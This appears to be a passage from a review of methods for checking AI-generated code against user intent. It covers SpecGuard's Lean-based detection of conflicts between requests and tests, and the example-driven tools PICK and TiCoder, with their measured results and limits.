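SpecGuard looks for contradictions between a request and its tests before an agent starts work. One language model reads the request and the code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification that can calculate the intended result. A second model translates the tests into the same formal language. A third connects the two, and Lean then checks whether the specification fails any of the tests. If it does, Lean produces a proof that no program can satisfy both the specification and the tests. When SpecGuard cannot produce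 a full proof, it may still find a conflict by running the specification, or report that the result is inconclusive.

Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of SWE-bench tasks to contradict the request. They compared SpecGuard with a language-model judge that read the task and gave a verdict by majority vote. SpecGuard and the judge both used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Outcome | SpecGuard | Judge |
|---|---|---|
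| Altered tests: conflict reported | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Altered tests: no conflict reported | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Altered tests: inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| Original tests: conflict reported | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge reported slightly more of the real conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard missed far fewer conflicts outright, mainly because it gave no verdict on about a third of the tasks. Its advantage is that most of its reports came with a proof, and these proofs covered 51.1% of the altered tasks. With another model, Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard detected 72.8% of the conflicts.

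False alarms matter more when conflicts are uncommon. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 tasks contained a conflict, SpecGuard would flag about 57 of them, along with 54 tasks that had none. The judge would flag 60 tasks with conflicts and 21 without. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real conflicts, because the comparison assumes that the original tests are sound, and OpenAI's audit found many unsound ones.

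The proof covers only the formal versions of the request and the tests, so a poor translation can produce a valid proof of a conflict that does not exist. When Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 proofs by hand, they judged 52 faithful to the original task. Requests that allow several answers are particularly risky because the formal specification calculates only one, so a test that expects another acceptable answer could look like a contradiction. SpecGuard is meant to return "inconclusive" in such cases.

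SpecGuard also did less well on naturally occurring faults. It was tested on 22 real conflicts from recent software projects, which were not selected for being easy to formalise. SpecGuard detected nine and proved eight of those nine.

SpecGuard and SWE-Proof handle conflicts between a request and its tests in opposite ways. Biyani and Dvijotham treat the request as the authority and hide the tests from the model that interprets the request, so that a bad test cannot influence the specification. Ma and colleagues use the tests as evidence of the intent, which helps when the request is vague but can put a bad test's requirements into the specification. Their method produced acceptable specifications for 242 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but this does not show that those tasks were fair to someone who had read only the request.

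### Letting users choose by example

Users can often recognise a right answer even if they cannot read a formal specification. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, describes a tool called PICK that uses this ability. A language model writes usually about four candidate specifications, and PICK looks for examples that some of them accept and others reject. The user's verdict on each example counts for or against every candidate.

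In one example, the user wants a regular expression (a pattern that describes a set of strings) for Unix file paths. PICK removes a candidate pattern once it has conflicted with the user's judgement twice.

| String | User's verdict | Candidates that accept it | Candidate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| /a/a | Accept | 1 and 4 | None |
| ../a/ | Accept | 2 and 4 | 3 |
| /a | Accept | 1 and 4 | 2 |
| // | Reject | 1 | 1 |

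After four verdicts, only the fourth candidate remains. The user has not had to read any of the patterns, which can be several lines long and very hard to check. In early trials, PICK removed a candidate after a single disagreement, and many participants ended up with no candidates. Requiring two disagreements made this less common, since one careless answer could no longer remove the right pattern.

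In controlled studies, PICK significantly improved users' accuracy with regular expressions and data access policies. It also let novices perform as well as trained participants in linear temporal logic, a language for describing how a system should behave over time.

PICK works only with languages in which a computer can calculate exactly where two candidates differ, which no algorithm can do for all ordinary programs. The tool TiCoder instead runs candidate programs on test inputs and asks the user about inputs on which their outputs differ. In Lahiri's example, a user asks for a program that returns the elements shared by two lists. The user approves [2,3] as the answer for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] but rejects [2,2] for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], so TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated elements.

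In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. Participants also found the work less mentally demanding. The study was small and used benchmark problems, so the improvement could differ in a large software project, where the right output for an input may be much harder to recognise.

Both tools need candidates that differ in the right way. If a language model misreads a request the same way every time, as Richter and Papadakis often observed, the tools have no revealing example to show the user. Prasad and colleagues suggest using several models, or altering candidates to reflect misunderstandings people are known to have. PICK also lets users add their own examples. If every candidate gets two of these wrong, PICK removes all the candidates and the user learns that none was suitable.
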